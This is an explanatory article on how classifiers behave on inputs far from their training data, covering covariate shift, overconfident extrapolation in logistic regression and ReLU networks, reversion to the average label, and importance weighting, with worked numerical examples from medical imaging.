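# How classifiers should predict where training data is sparse

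## The question and the terms it needs

A classifier is a rule, learned from labelled examples, that assigns a category to an input, such as a diagnosis to an X-ray or "spam" to a message. Later inputs often come from a different population from the examples, although the usual theory assumes they come from the same one. People who answer a survey, for example, differ from people who ignore it, and the patients in a medical study differ from patients at large. The classifier must still return something for every input, and researchers disagree about what it should return for kinds of input that its examples hardly cover.

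Children are scarce in public medical imaging data. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) counted 4,558 children among 489,743 patients in the datasets with usable age information. They also trained neural networks on four collections of mostly adult chest X-rays to detect cardiomegaly, an abnormally enlarged heart, and then ran them on healthy children aged 0 to 10. The younger the child, the more often the networks falsely reported an enlarged heart, whichever collection they were trained on (the correlation between age and the rate of false alarms was −0.93). The likely cause is that a small child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, which is why doctors accept a higher ratio of heart to chest in children before they call a heart enlarged. Matching the contrast of the images did not fix the problem.

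A rule learned from adults does not always do so badly on children. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics*, trained a pneumonia detector on adult X-rays and tested it on 5,856 images of children aged one to five. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a random pneumonia image gets a higher score than a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It fell from 0.95 on adults to 0.82 on children, which they judged good enough to be useful. Accuracy on children was 75%, but 73% of those images showed pneumonia, so always answering "pneumonia" would have been nearly as accurate.

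A heart classifier trained on adult X-rays can do one of four things with the X-ray of a three-year-old. It can extrapolate, applying the pattern it learned from adults as though the child were an adult. It can make a uniform prediction, giving "enlarged" and "normal" a probability of one half each. It can fall back on the average label, so that if 10% of the adult images showed an enlarged heart, it returns 10% for the child, whatever the image looks like. Or it can abstain, which means giving no label and either taking a stated penalty or leaving the decision to a radiologist.

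### Terms

A probabilistic classifier returns a probability for each label. P̂(y|x) is the probability it gives to label y at input x, and P(y|x) is the true probability. With two labels, 0 and 1, the single number p = P̂(1|x) determines both predicted probabilities. The log-odds of the prediction are log(p / (1 − p)), where log is the natural logarithm. They are zero when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9, and about −2.2 when p is 0.1.

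Logistic regression is the standard simple model of this kind. It makes the log-odds a weighted sum of the input's features, so for one numerical input x

log-odds = a + bx, or equivalently p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)).

Fitting the model means choosing a and b to minimise the log loss over the training examples. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true label. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, and a uniform prediction over two classes has a loss of 1 bit whichever label is true. A prediction of 0.99 has a loss of 0.014 bits when it is right and 6.6 bits when it is wrong.

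Log loss also explains why the average label is a natural fallback. Suppose a fraction q of the training labels are 1 and the classifier must give the same p to every input. Its average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q, the average label. This prediction is called the optimal constant solution.

The source distribution is the distribution of inputs that the labelled training data came from, and the target distribution is the one on which the classifier will make its predictions. The names are those of Liu and Ziebart, in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, a 2014 paper that contrasts extrapolation with uniform prediction. Covariate shift is the case in which the two differ only in which inputs occur. In the notation of Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, adapted to these names,

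P_src(x) ≠ P_trg(x), but P_src(y|x) = P_trg(y|x).

Whether the heart example fits this definition depends on what counts as the input. If the input is only the ratio of heart to chest, the example does not fit, because the same ratio can be healthy in a toddler and a sign of disease in an adult. If the input is the whole image, from which a radiologist could tell a toddler from an adult, the example can fit, because the toddler's image is an input that the adult data never contained. Under covariate shift, one fixed rule produces the labels everywhere, but few training points show what that rule is in the places that matter.

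The support of a distribution is the set of inputs where its density is above zero. Some methods need the source's support to cover the target's, meaning that P_trg(x) > 0 implies P_src(x) > 0. Source data collected only from adults fails this condition if the target includes infants. The term "sparse region" is broader and refers to any part of the input space with few or no labelled training points relative to how often target inputs fall there.

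Two ratios measure sparseness at a point. The importance weight is the target density divided by the source density,

w(x) = P_trg(x) / P_src(x),

and it is large where training data is scarce. The density ratio r(x) = P_src(x) / P_trg(x) is its inverse. Usage varies between authors, and Kimura and Hino use the letter r for target over source.

A classifier is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives probability p for a label, a fraction p have that label. As a formula, P(y = 1 | P̂(1|x) = p) = p for every p that the classifier returns. Calibration is relative to a distribution of inputs. A classifier that always gives a 10% probability of an enlarged heart is calibrated on adults if 10% of them have one, but badly calibrated on children if only 2% do.

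### The running example

A small example puts numbers on these quantities. There is one input x and there are two classes. Source inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and target inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Logistic regression, fitted to the source data, has log-odds 1.5x. Dividing the two normal densities gives

w(x) = ½ · e^(3x²/8).

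| x | Source density | Target density | Importance weight w(x) | Density ratio r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.199 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.176 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.121 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.065 | 14.6 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.027 | 202 | 0.005 |

The weight passes 1 at about x = 1.36 and then climbs steeply. On average, two or three of every 1,000 source inputs lie more than 3 from zero, compared with about 134 of every 1,000 target inputs. The support of both distributions is the entire real line, so the support condition holds everywhere. But fewer than one source input in 15,000 lies more than 4 from zero, so a training set of ordinary size will probably contain none. The fitted formula still gives class 1 a probability of 0.998 at x = 4.

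Because the example is symmetric around zero, half of the training labels fall in each class on average, so the average-label prediction is the same as the uniform prediction. If 10% of hearts were enlarged, the average-label prediction would be a 10% chance of enlargement, far from the uniform prediction of 50%.

### Why the training data leave the question open

Training labels determine a pattern only where there are training points. Suppose the true log-odds in the example are 1.5x between −3 and 3 and drop to zero beyond. In a training set of 1,000 points, only two or three labels would help distinguish this rule from one that uses 1.5x everywhere. In use, the two rules would differ on 134 of every 1,000 inputs.

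Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, study the same difficulty with a numerical output in place of a label. Their training window runs from −π to π. One candidate rule is sin(x). The other is its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880.

The sine is 0 at x = π, 2π and 3π, while the polynomial is 0.007 at π, 11.9 at 2π and about 796 at 3π.

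They trained two versions of a neural network on points from the sine, both with five hidden layers of 256 units. The first took x as input and the second took the pair (sin x, cos x). Inside the window each was off by 0.3%, measured as average error relative to the average size of the true values. Between π and 3π the first was off by 155.9% and the second by 0.3%. The difference came from the assumption that the pattern repeats, which was built into the second network's input and not learned from the data. If the polynomial had been the true rule, the second network's predictions there would have been off by 99.8%.

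The argument has a general form. Call two rules equivalent on the window, to a tolerance ε, if the root-mean-square difference between them over the training inputs is at most ε. Suppose one of the two generated n training values, with normal noise of standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that any procedure for choosing between the rules from these data has, for at least one of them, a probability of choosing correctly no higher than

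Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For the sine and the polynomial ε is about 0.0016. With σ = 0.1 and 1,000 points the bound comes to 0.60, not much better than a coin toss. Cross-validation, the common practice of scoring candidates on held-out training data, is one of the procedures that the bound covers.

The bound weakens as n grows or the noise shrinks, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that it is vacuous for the noiseless sine experiment. Exact values would separate the two rules in principle, but selection is less reliable in practice. In a further test, again with too little noise for the bound to matter, cross-validation was used to choose among four representations of x, and in 56 of 300 trials it selected a polynomial over the correct sine and cosine.

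The ambiguity also appears when the features stay the same. In *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026), ten networks with random starting weights learned from noiseless data. At each of three region sizes, they agreed inside the training region and tended to diverge outside it. The paper concludes that this rules out generalisation. The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion, because a network whose built-in tendencies happened to match the true rule would still be right outside the region, although the training data could not identify that network.

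More data of the same kind may not help. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in science, explains that if two mechanisms produce the same distribution of observations but differ on the quantity of interest, no estimator can be right about both, at any sample size. For example, a million more adult X-rays would not help determine how to label infant X-rays unless some assumption connected infants to adults. The running example is less severe because its source density is positive everywhere. Enough data would reveal the true rule at x = 4, but that would take a great many points because so few land near there.

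### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

The no-free-lunch theorem looks like a stronger version of the same argument. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove it by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the training data fix the labels of m inputs, then k^(n−m) labelling rules agree with all the data. For any unseen input and any label, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these rules assign that label to that input. If every rule is treated as equally probable before seeing the data, each label for an unseen input therefore has probability 1/k, which is the uniform prediction.

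The example uses the numbers 0 to 18 as both inputs and labels. In the training data, 4 is labeled 4, 8 is labeled 8 and 11 is labeled 11. The rule f(x) = x fits these data, and so does f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) modulo 19, which gives 0 the label 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit in all, and equal numbers of them assign 0 each of the nineteen possible labels.

The count is a flawed argument for uniform predictions in sparse regions because it gives the same result for every unseen input, however close that input is to the training data. In a finely divided version of the running example, it would require a uniform prediction at an unseen point near x = 0.5, with hundreds of training points around it, as well as at x = 4. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) attribute this flaw to weighting all rules equally. Following earlier critics,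 they point out that this weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and they find no good argument for it in the work of Wolpert, who introduced the theorems in the 1990s.

The result also depends on the loss function. The standard version of the theorem counts errors, and every classifier then ties because, averaged over all rules with two labels, each is wrong on half of the unseen inputs. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) notes that the tie depends on conditions on the loss. Log loss breaks the tie. If both labels are equally likely, a prediction of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit and a prediction of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.74 bits. Weighting all rules equally therefore favours the uniform prediction under log loss, but only because that weighting makes both labels equally likely for every unseen input.

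Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim, that any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. So every such procedure has an inductive bias, a built-in preference among rules that fit the data equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to a sequence of learning problems, so past experience cannot supply that preference from nothing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald would have users state the bias as a model and ask only that the learning method do as well as possible relative to that model. In logistic regression, the model is that the log-odds are linear in the features.

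An ordinary modelling assumption, such as that nearby inputs have similar labels, is enough to get around the no-free-lunch count, because the training points then carry information about their neighbours. It does not solve the problem with the sine. Aguilar and colleagues stress that the sine and the polynomial are both smooth and simple, so assuming smoothness gives no reason to choose between them at 2π. Data from just outside the window do give a reason. When they scored the four candidates on a narrow strip past the window's edge, the correct one won all 300 trials.

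## What logistic regression and neural networks do far from their data

Logistic regression extrapolates because its log-odds follow the same straight line at every distance from the training data. The formula has no term for how much training data is nearby. In the running example, where the log-odds are 1.5x, the probability of class 1 is about 0.82 at x = 1, 0.95 at x = 2, 0.989 at x = 3 and 0.9975 at x = 4.

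If the line continues beyond the data, the confident prediction at x = 4 has an expected log loss of only 0.025 bits. If the labels beyond x = 3 are coin tosses instead, its expected loss is 4.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a uniform prediction.

With several features, the log-odds are a + b·x, where b is the list of weights and b·x is the sum of each feature times its weight. Along a ray of points αu, where the direction u is fixed and the distance α grows, the log-odds are a + α(b·u). They go to plus or minus infinity unless u is at right angles to b, which makes b·u zero. Confidence, the highest probability given to any class, therefore tends to 1 along almost every ray.

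The probability can approach 1 very slowly. In a space with many dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to b, and the cosine of the angle between b and a random direction in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d. If d is 10,000 and b has length 1.5, moving 4 units in a random direction changes the log-odds by about 0.06. In the one-dimensional running example, the same move changes them by 6.

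### Separable data and weight penalties

The slope in the running example stays finite because the classes overlap. About a quarter of the labels fall on the less probable side of zero, and a much steeper line would have a large loss on those points. Training data are separable when some linear boundary splits the classes without error, and in that case the slope can grow without limit.

Suppose the four training points are −2 and −1 in class 0 and 1 and 2 in class 1. With the boundary at zero and slope b, a training point at x contributes a loss of log(1 + e^(−b|x|)). This falls whenever b rises, so no finite slope minimises the average loss, which is 0.32 bits at b = 1, 0.005 bits at b = 5 and 0.00003 bits at b = 10. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, keeps raising the slope for as long as it runs. The predicted probability of class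 1 at x = 0.5, in the empty gap between the classes, therefore depends on when training stops. It is 0.62 at b = 1, 0.92 at b = 5 and 0.993 at b = 10.

Data are usually separable when there are more features than examples, because a linear boundary can then split almost any set of points, however they are labelled. This is common with images, which have thousands of pixels.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty, such as a multiple of b², to the training loss. Beyond some slope the penalty grows faster than the loss falls, so the best slope is finite. But with any slope other than zero, the probability still approaches 0 or 1 far from the data. If a penalty halved the slope in the running example to 0.75, the probability at x = 4 would fall from 0.9975 to 0.95, but it would reach 0.9975 again at x = 8. An overwhelming penalty pushes the slope to zero, but because the intercept a is normally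 not penalized, the classifier then returns the average label everywhere, including where it has plenty of data.

### Why ReLU networks become certain

A neural network passes its input through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the values it receives, adds constants called biases, and applies a fixed function called the activation. The most common activation in image classifiers is the ReLU, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces a score f_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

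P̂(k|x) = e^(f_k(x)) / Σ_l e^(f_l(x)).

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks behave like logistic regression at a great distance. A network with one input and two ReLU units shows why:

log-odds = 3·max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x − 1) − 3.

To the left of −1, both units output zero and the log-odds are −3. Between −1 and 1, the log-odds are 3x. To the right of 1, they are x + 2, which gives a probability of 0.9975 at x = 4 and 0.999994 at x = 10. The log-odds function is made of straight pieces, and the last piece on each side extends indefinitely.

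The same holds with more inputs and layers. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is affine (a linear function plus a constant). Each pattern applies in a region with flat faces, and there are finitely many regions. Convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling preserve this structure.

The proof then follows a ray outwards from the origin. The regions are convex, so the segment between any two points of a region lies inside it, and a ray that has left a region cannot come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one. From there on, the scores are f_k(αx) = α(v_k·x) + a_k, with v_k and a_k fixed. Let k* be the class with the largest v_k·x. Its probability is

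1 / (1 + Σ_(l≠k*) exp(α(v_l − v_k*)·x + a_l − a_k*)).

Every exponent goes to minus infinity as α grows, so the probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear part v in any region. The two-unit network above violates this condition on its left side, where its log-odds are constant and the probability of class 1 stays at 0.047 however far out the input is. Hein and colleagues consider such a violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. The theorem covers "almost any" direction, not every direction, because two classes can tie for the largest v_k·x.

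Measurements on small networks suggest that a network's output can level off to a constant on one side of its data, but rarely does. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² on the interval from −3 to 3 with 15 networks that used the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and goes to zero in the other. Fourteen of the 15 networks contained some units that grew to the left and some that grew to the right, so their outputs grew without bound on both sides. In the remaining network, every unit grew to the right, and the output returned to a constant on the left. These networks predicted a number rather than a class, but a classifier computes its scores in the same way.

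### Temperature scaling and reject thresholds

Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident networks, divides every score by a constant T, chosen on held-out data, before the softmax. With T = 2 the log-odds halve, which in the running example has the same effect as halving the slope. The network still reaches any given confidence, but at twice the distance.

A reject threshold, which makes a classifier refuse to answer when its confidence is too low, does worse. If the running example's classifier must be at least 90% confident to answer, it refuses inputs within about 1.46 of zero, which are 86% of source inputs. Those refusals are reasonable because the labels there are ambiguous, but the classifier answers every input farther from zero, including all those in the sparse regions.

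A classifier could instead refuse inputs for which its confidence is suspiciously high. That would catch x = 4 in the running example, but with many features, an ordinary input can reach the same log-odds when several features agree. Any correction that uses only the scores must treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike if their scores match. Hein and colleagues conclude that solving the problem requires changing the network or its training.

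### Networks whose scores level off

A radial basis function network, or RBF network, has a different limit. It places a bump at each training point x_l and adds up the bumps to score each class:

f_k(x) = Σ_l c_kl · e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

Far from all the training points every bump is close to zero, so all the scores are close to zero and the softmax gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest value, over pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their coefficients. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

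r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

For two classes, with γ = 1, A = 20 and ε = 0.01, the distance is 2.63. Setting γ = 0.25 makes the bumps twice as wide and doubles the distance to 5.26. So the designer's choice of γ determines where the network stops extrapolating.

The prediction becomes uniform far from the data only because this network has no constant term. If a constant were added to each score, the bumps would still fade there, and the prediction would be the softmax of the constants. If the constants matched an average label of 0.9, the network would predict 0.9 far from its data.

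Many modern networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to have mean zero and variance one. Doubling all the values has almost no effect on the operation's output. A network with layer normalisation is not piecewise affine, so the ReLU theorem does not cover it. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent with squared loss. They proved that, without layer normalisation, some training set makes the expected output over random starting weights grow without limit. One layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps this expected output bounded for every training set.

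Ziomek and colleagues also fitted small networks, with two layers of 128 units, to a sine, a line and a parabola. Without layer normalisation, the networks continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the data. With it, they soon levelled off. The guarantee that outputs stay bounded depends on gradient descent, as the researchers show that some networks with layer normalisation fit the training data just as well but have unbounded outputs.

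A classifier can be very confident even if its score is bounded. If the log-odds level off at 6, the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9975 to everything further out. The level also need not match anything in the data. Rocha and colleagues fitted the parabola with a network of sigmoid units, which are flat on both sides. The parabola is 9 at both edges of the training interval, but the network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, which would mean near certainty if these values were log-odds.

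### Images cannot grow forever

The ReLU theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but the pixel values of images lie between 0 and 1. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes).

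Most of the scaled-up images were no longer valid, so Hein and colleagues also projected them back into the permitted range. The networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the projected images. Strong scaling followed by this projection turns grey noise into high-contrast noise, which is a valid image.

Without scaling, the results were less extreme. The table gives average confidence for normally trained networks, all of which already had a penalty on their weights.

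| Trained on | Own test images | Other image collections | Random noise | Noise altered to raise confidence | Uniform prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 0.1 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.01 |

Each network was less confident on unfamiliar images than on its own test images, the reverse of what the theorem would suggest, but its confidence was still far above that of a uniform prediction. The column for altered noise comes from a search that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 to make the network as confident as possible. Some meaningless images within the permitted range, close to ordinary noise, therefore get near-certain predictions, though ordinary noise usually does not. Training the network to give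 uniform outputs on noise images lowers these confidences, but enough scaling still restores high confidence.

### Reversion to the average label

The drop in confidence on unfamiliar images may be part of a wider pattern. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) proposes that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions approach the optimal constant solution. For a classifier trained with log loss, that is the average label in the training data.

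They tested this on eight datasets. Some of the shifts from training to test data were artificial, such as noise and blur added to photographs. Others were natural, such as from photographs of objects to sketches and artistic renderings of them, or from product pictures of furniture to clip art. The test data also included photographs of new subclasses of known classes, skin images from another country, and Amazon reviews by other users. The networks included convolutional image classifiers and a small transformer for text.

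Measuring the trend required a scale for how unfamiliar a set of inputs is. Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs, and used the average probability it gave to "new" on the new inputs. A score of 0.5 means that it could not tell them apart, and 1 means that it separated them perfectly. For the distance between a prediction P̂ and the average label Q they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

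Σ_k P̂(k|x) · log(P̂(k|x) / Q(k)),

averaged over the new inputs. It is zero when the two agree.

The more distinguishable the new inputs were, the closer the predictions came to the average label. The pattern also held for two losses besides log loss. One was squared error on predicted rewards, used in an experiment on declining to answer, and the other was a loss for networks that predict a number and its variance. In those networks, the predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, towards the large variance that is optimal for a network that ignores its input. This rules out the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs merely shrink every output towards zero.

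Both measures have weaknesses, some of which Kang and colleagues point out. A set of new inputs can be easy to distinguish from the training data and still easy to classify, for instance if it is a narrow subset of that data. Average distances can only be compared between sets with similar label frequencies. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified, to strengthen the shift. Models tend to be less confident on their errors, so this selection may explain some of the movement towards the average label in that dataset.

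Two kinds of input moved predictions away from the average label instead of towards it. The first was MNIST digits that Kang and colleagues altered with a standard method for fooling classifiers, although these digits were easier to distinguish from the training data than ordinary test digits. The second was face images with scattered bright and dark pixels, given to a network that estimates age. The network predicted higher ages for these images, whereas blur moved its predictions towards the average. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

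### What remains when the features shrink

Kang and colleagues traced the pattern to the network's weights and biases. Each layer computes Wφ(x) + β before its activation, where φ(x) is the layer's input, W its weights and β its biases. The weights in a trained network respond strongly to only a few directions of φ, and training inputs mostly lie along those directions. Unfamiliar inputs lie along them less, so Wφ(x) is smaller. This reduction builds up from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output.

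The other part of the explanation is the output that the biases produce on their own. Kang and colleagues computed this output by setting the incoming signal at a late layer to zero. It closely matched the average label in a classifier and the best constant reward in a reward-predicting network. They measured both effects in networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found similar trends in a larger ImageNet network.

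A formula for networks trained by gradient descent makes the role of the biases plainer. Domingos derived it in 2020, and Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended it to the randomised training methods used in practice. For a network with smooth activations and a single output f, the output at the end of training is

f_end(x) = f_start(x) − (1/N) Σ_n ∫ K_t(x, x_n) · g_n(t) dt.

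Here g_n(t) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output at training point n. K_t(x, x_n) is the inner product of the output's weight gradients at x and x_n, and it measures how much a weight change that alters the output at x_n also alters the output at x. If K is zero for every training point throughout training, the prediction at x doesn't change. A final bias adds 1 to K for every pair of inputs, because raising it by one unit raises every output by one unit. The prediction at x therefore still receives the correction made through the bias, even if the gradients for all other weights at x are orthogonal to those at every training point.

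Kang and colleagues' theory covers a narrower case than their experiments. It assumes two classes, ReLU networks without biases, inputs of length at most 1, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps until the training loss reaches zero. As in separable logistic regression, the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges. In deep, wide networks of this kind, each layer's weights respond almost entirely to a single direction in the layer's input. The theorem bounds the average output for inputs whose internal values have little or no component along that direction. As printed, the bound has a second term that stays close to a fixed constant in deep networks, even when that component is zero. An earlier line of the proof has a smaller term that does shrink with depth. The claim that real unfamiliar inputs have little component along this direction is a hypothesis, and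 the evidence for it comes from measurements.

A further result is that, when one bias is added to the final layer, its value is proportional to the sum of the labels (−1 or +1) of the training points closest to the boundary. The bias therefore reflects the average training label only if those points have a similar mix of labels to the full training set. If 90% of all training labels were +1 but the points at the boundary were evenly split, the bias would be zero and the network would revert to a probability of one half.

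### Two directions away from the data

The two findings are consistent if we consider each direction away from the data separately. Suppose a classifier has two input features, s and t, and t was always zero in training. Gradient descent then never changes the weight on t, and a small starting value or a penalty on the weights keeps it near zero. Let the fitted log-odds be 2.2 + 1.5s, where 2.2 is the log-odds for an average label of 90%.

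| Input (s, t) | How it differs from the training data | Log-odds | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | familiar | 5.2 | 0.994 |
| (8, 0) | scaled outwards | 14.2 | 0.9999993 |
| (0, 8) | in a new direction | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| (0.1, 8) | almost entirely in a new direction | 2.35 | 0.91 |
| (10, 800) | the previous input times 100 | 17.2 | 0.99999997 |

The inputs (8, 0) and (0, 8) are equally far from the origin, but scaling a familiar input outwards makes the classifier certain, while moving in the new direction returns its prediction to the average label. The last two rows show why the ReLU theorem still holds. Almost every direction has some component along s, and enough scaling makes that component dominate. Real images cannot be scaled by 100, and the theory of Kang and colleagues keeps inputs within a fixed distance, so neither reaches the theorem's limit.

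The running example has only one feature, so any input far from its data is a scaled-up version of a familiar one, and the classifier becomes certain. An image can vary in thousands of directions, and most unfamiliar images differ from the training images in many directions with weights near zero. The exceptions are images that lie along directions with large weights, either by chance, as when speckles resemble wrinkles, or because someone constructed them that way.

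Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings differently. They limit the growth result to networks that predict unbounded numbers without normalisation, partly because a softmax output cannot exceed 1. But a classifier's scores can still grow, which is how the probability of one class approaches 1. Normalisation doesn't fully explain the difference either, since Kang and colleagues found similar shrinkage inside networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither. The number of dimensions, which Rocha and colleagues also mention, explains more.

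Reversion to the average label can also be partial. In the confidence table, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence ranged from 0.74 to 0.80 on photographs and digits from other collections. Full reversion would have given a confidence of 0.1, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes with equal numbers of images.

### The average label can be a confident prediction

With balanced classes, the average label and the uniform prediction are the same, so a network that reverts to the average label also appears to become uncertain. With 90% of training labels in one class, a network that reverts completely gives that class a probability of 0.9 for every unfamiliar input. With 99%, it gives 0.99. A classifier that rejects predictions with a confidence below 0.8 would accept all of these. Kang and colleagues describe the average label as the most cautious prediction, which is fair for ten equally common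 classes but not for a rare disease.

By their own measure of distance, a uniform prediction is 0.74 bits from a 90% average label, while a prediction of 0.999 is only 0.14 bits from it. A network trained on such data can therefore move away from the optimal constant solution as it becomes more uncertain on unfamiliar inputs.

Whether the average label is a better fallback than the uniform prediction depends on how common each label is among the unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that 10% of the adult X-rays in the earlier example show an enlarged heart, and that the network returns 10% for every child. If 2% of the children have an enlarged heart, the average log loss is 0.22 bits, compared with 1 bit for the uniform prediction. The average label is better as long as fewer than about 27% of the children have an enlarged heart. If half of them do, perhaps because a cardiac clinic referred them, its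 loss is 1.74 bits. This percentage can't be estimated from unlabelled X-rays of children without further assumptions.

### Evidence from larger models

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that tabular foundation models revert to a constant prediction far from their data. These models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, take an entire labelled table and a new row as input, and predict the new row's label without further training. The argument adapts an analysis by Nagler of how such a model compares the new row with the labelled ones. The model uses attention, which takes a weighted average of the labelled rows. Row j, with internal representation s_j, gets a weight proportional to e^(v(x)·W s_j), where v(x) represents the new row and W is a learned matrix. According to the argument, the weights are nearly equal when the new row resembles none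 of the labelled rows, so every such new row gets the same average over the whole table and therefore the same prediction.

Concluding that a new row far from the data gives the labelled rows nearly equal weights requires an assumption about its direction. Suppose two labelled rows lie at s = 1 and s = −1, and a new row at x gives them weights proportional to e^(xs). At x = 1 the nearer row has 88% of the weight, and at x = 4 it has 99.97%. Scaling the new row outwards concentrates the weight on the nearer labelled row, and the weights stay equal only if the new row has no component along s. A real model may normalise its inputs and representations, which would limit this effect. Nguyen and colleagues present the collapse to a constant as an idealised limit for a single attention layer. Their detection method needs only a weaker condition, that familiar and unfamiliar rows have nearly perpendicular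 internal representations. Even so, the bound in their main theorem required more separation than they found on any of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it.

An experiment on a language model suggests that the average label may be the wrong constant for models with extensive earlier training. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues finetuned (further trained) Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. They first measured how unfamiliar each question was by the probability that the original model gave to the correct answer.

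In one version of the finetuning data, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the familiar questions kept that even spread, but the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, half each. As test questions became less familiar, the model finetuned on the even data approached 25% for each letter. The other model approached 50% each for B and C, which is the average label of the unfamiliar examples rather than of the whole dataset. If a fifth of the examples were unfamiliar, for instance, the overall average would be 20% each for A and D and 30% each for B and C.

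Kang and colleagues explain the result through the training loss. The original model already represents familiar questions in a way that helps predict their answers, so finetuning can fit them one by one. Its representations of unfamiliar questions lack this useful information, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to learn the best single guess for the whole group. A test with open trivia questions supports this explanation. When they labelled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen examples, the model gave that answer equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

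The test questions in these experiments came from the same source as the finetuning questions, so the finetuning data included many unfamiliar questions from which the model could learn a default answer. A classifier trained only on adult X-rays has no labeled infant X-rays, and so no unfamiliar examples from which to learn a default.

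## Reweighting the training data towards the test distribution

A collection of adult X-rays may include a few from small patients that look more like a child's than the others do. Importance weighting makes errors on such images count more during training, in proportion to how much more common they are in the test distribution than in the training data. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when this is the best approach.

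### The identity

Write ℓ(x, y) for the loss of some fixed classifier on input x with label y. Its weighted loss, averaged over the source, is

E_src[w(x) · ℓ(x, y)] = ∫ Σ_y [P_trg(x) / P_src(x)] · ℓ(x, y) · P_src(x) · P_src(y|x) dx

= ∫ Σ_y ℓ(x, y) · P_trg(x) · P_trg(y|x) dx = E_trg[ℓ(x, y)].

The source density cancels, and P_trg(y|x) can replace P_src(y|x) because the two are equal under covariate shift. Training then minimises the average of w(x_i) · ℓ(x_i, y_i) over the n labelled source examples. For any fixed classifier, this average approaches the target loss as n grows. Setting the loss to 1 everywhere shows that the average weight under the source is 1.

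The guarantee holds only if the source distribution gives nonzero probability to every kind of input that occurs in the target distribution. If 20% of target patients are infants and the source has none, there are no infant examples to weight, so the weighted loss converges to the part of the target loss that comes from the other 80%.

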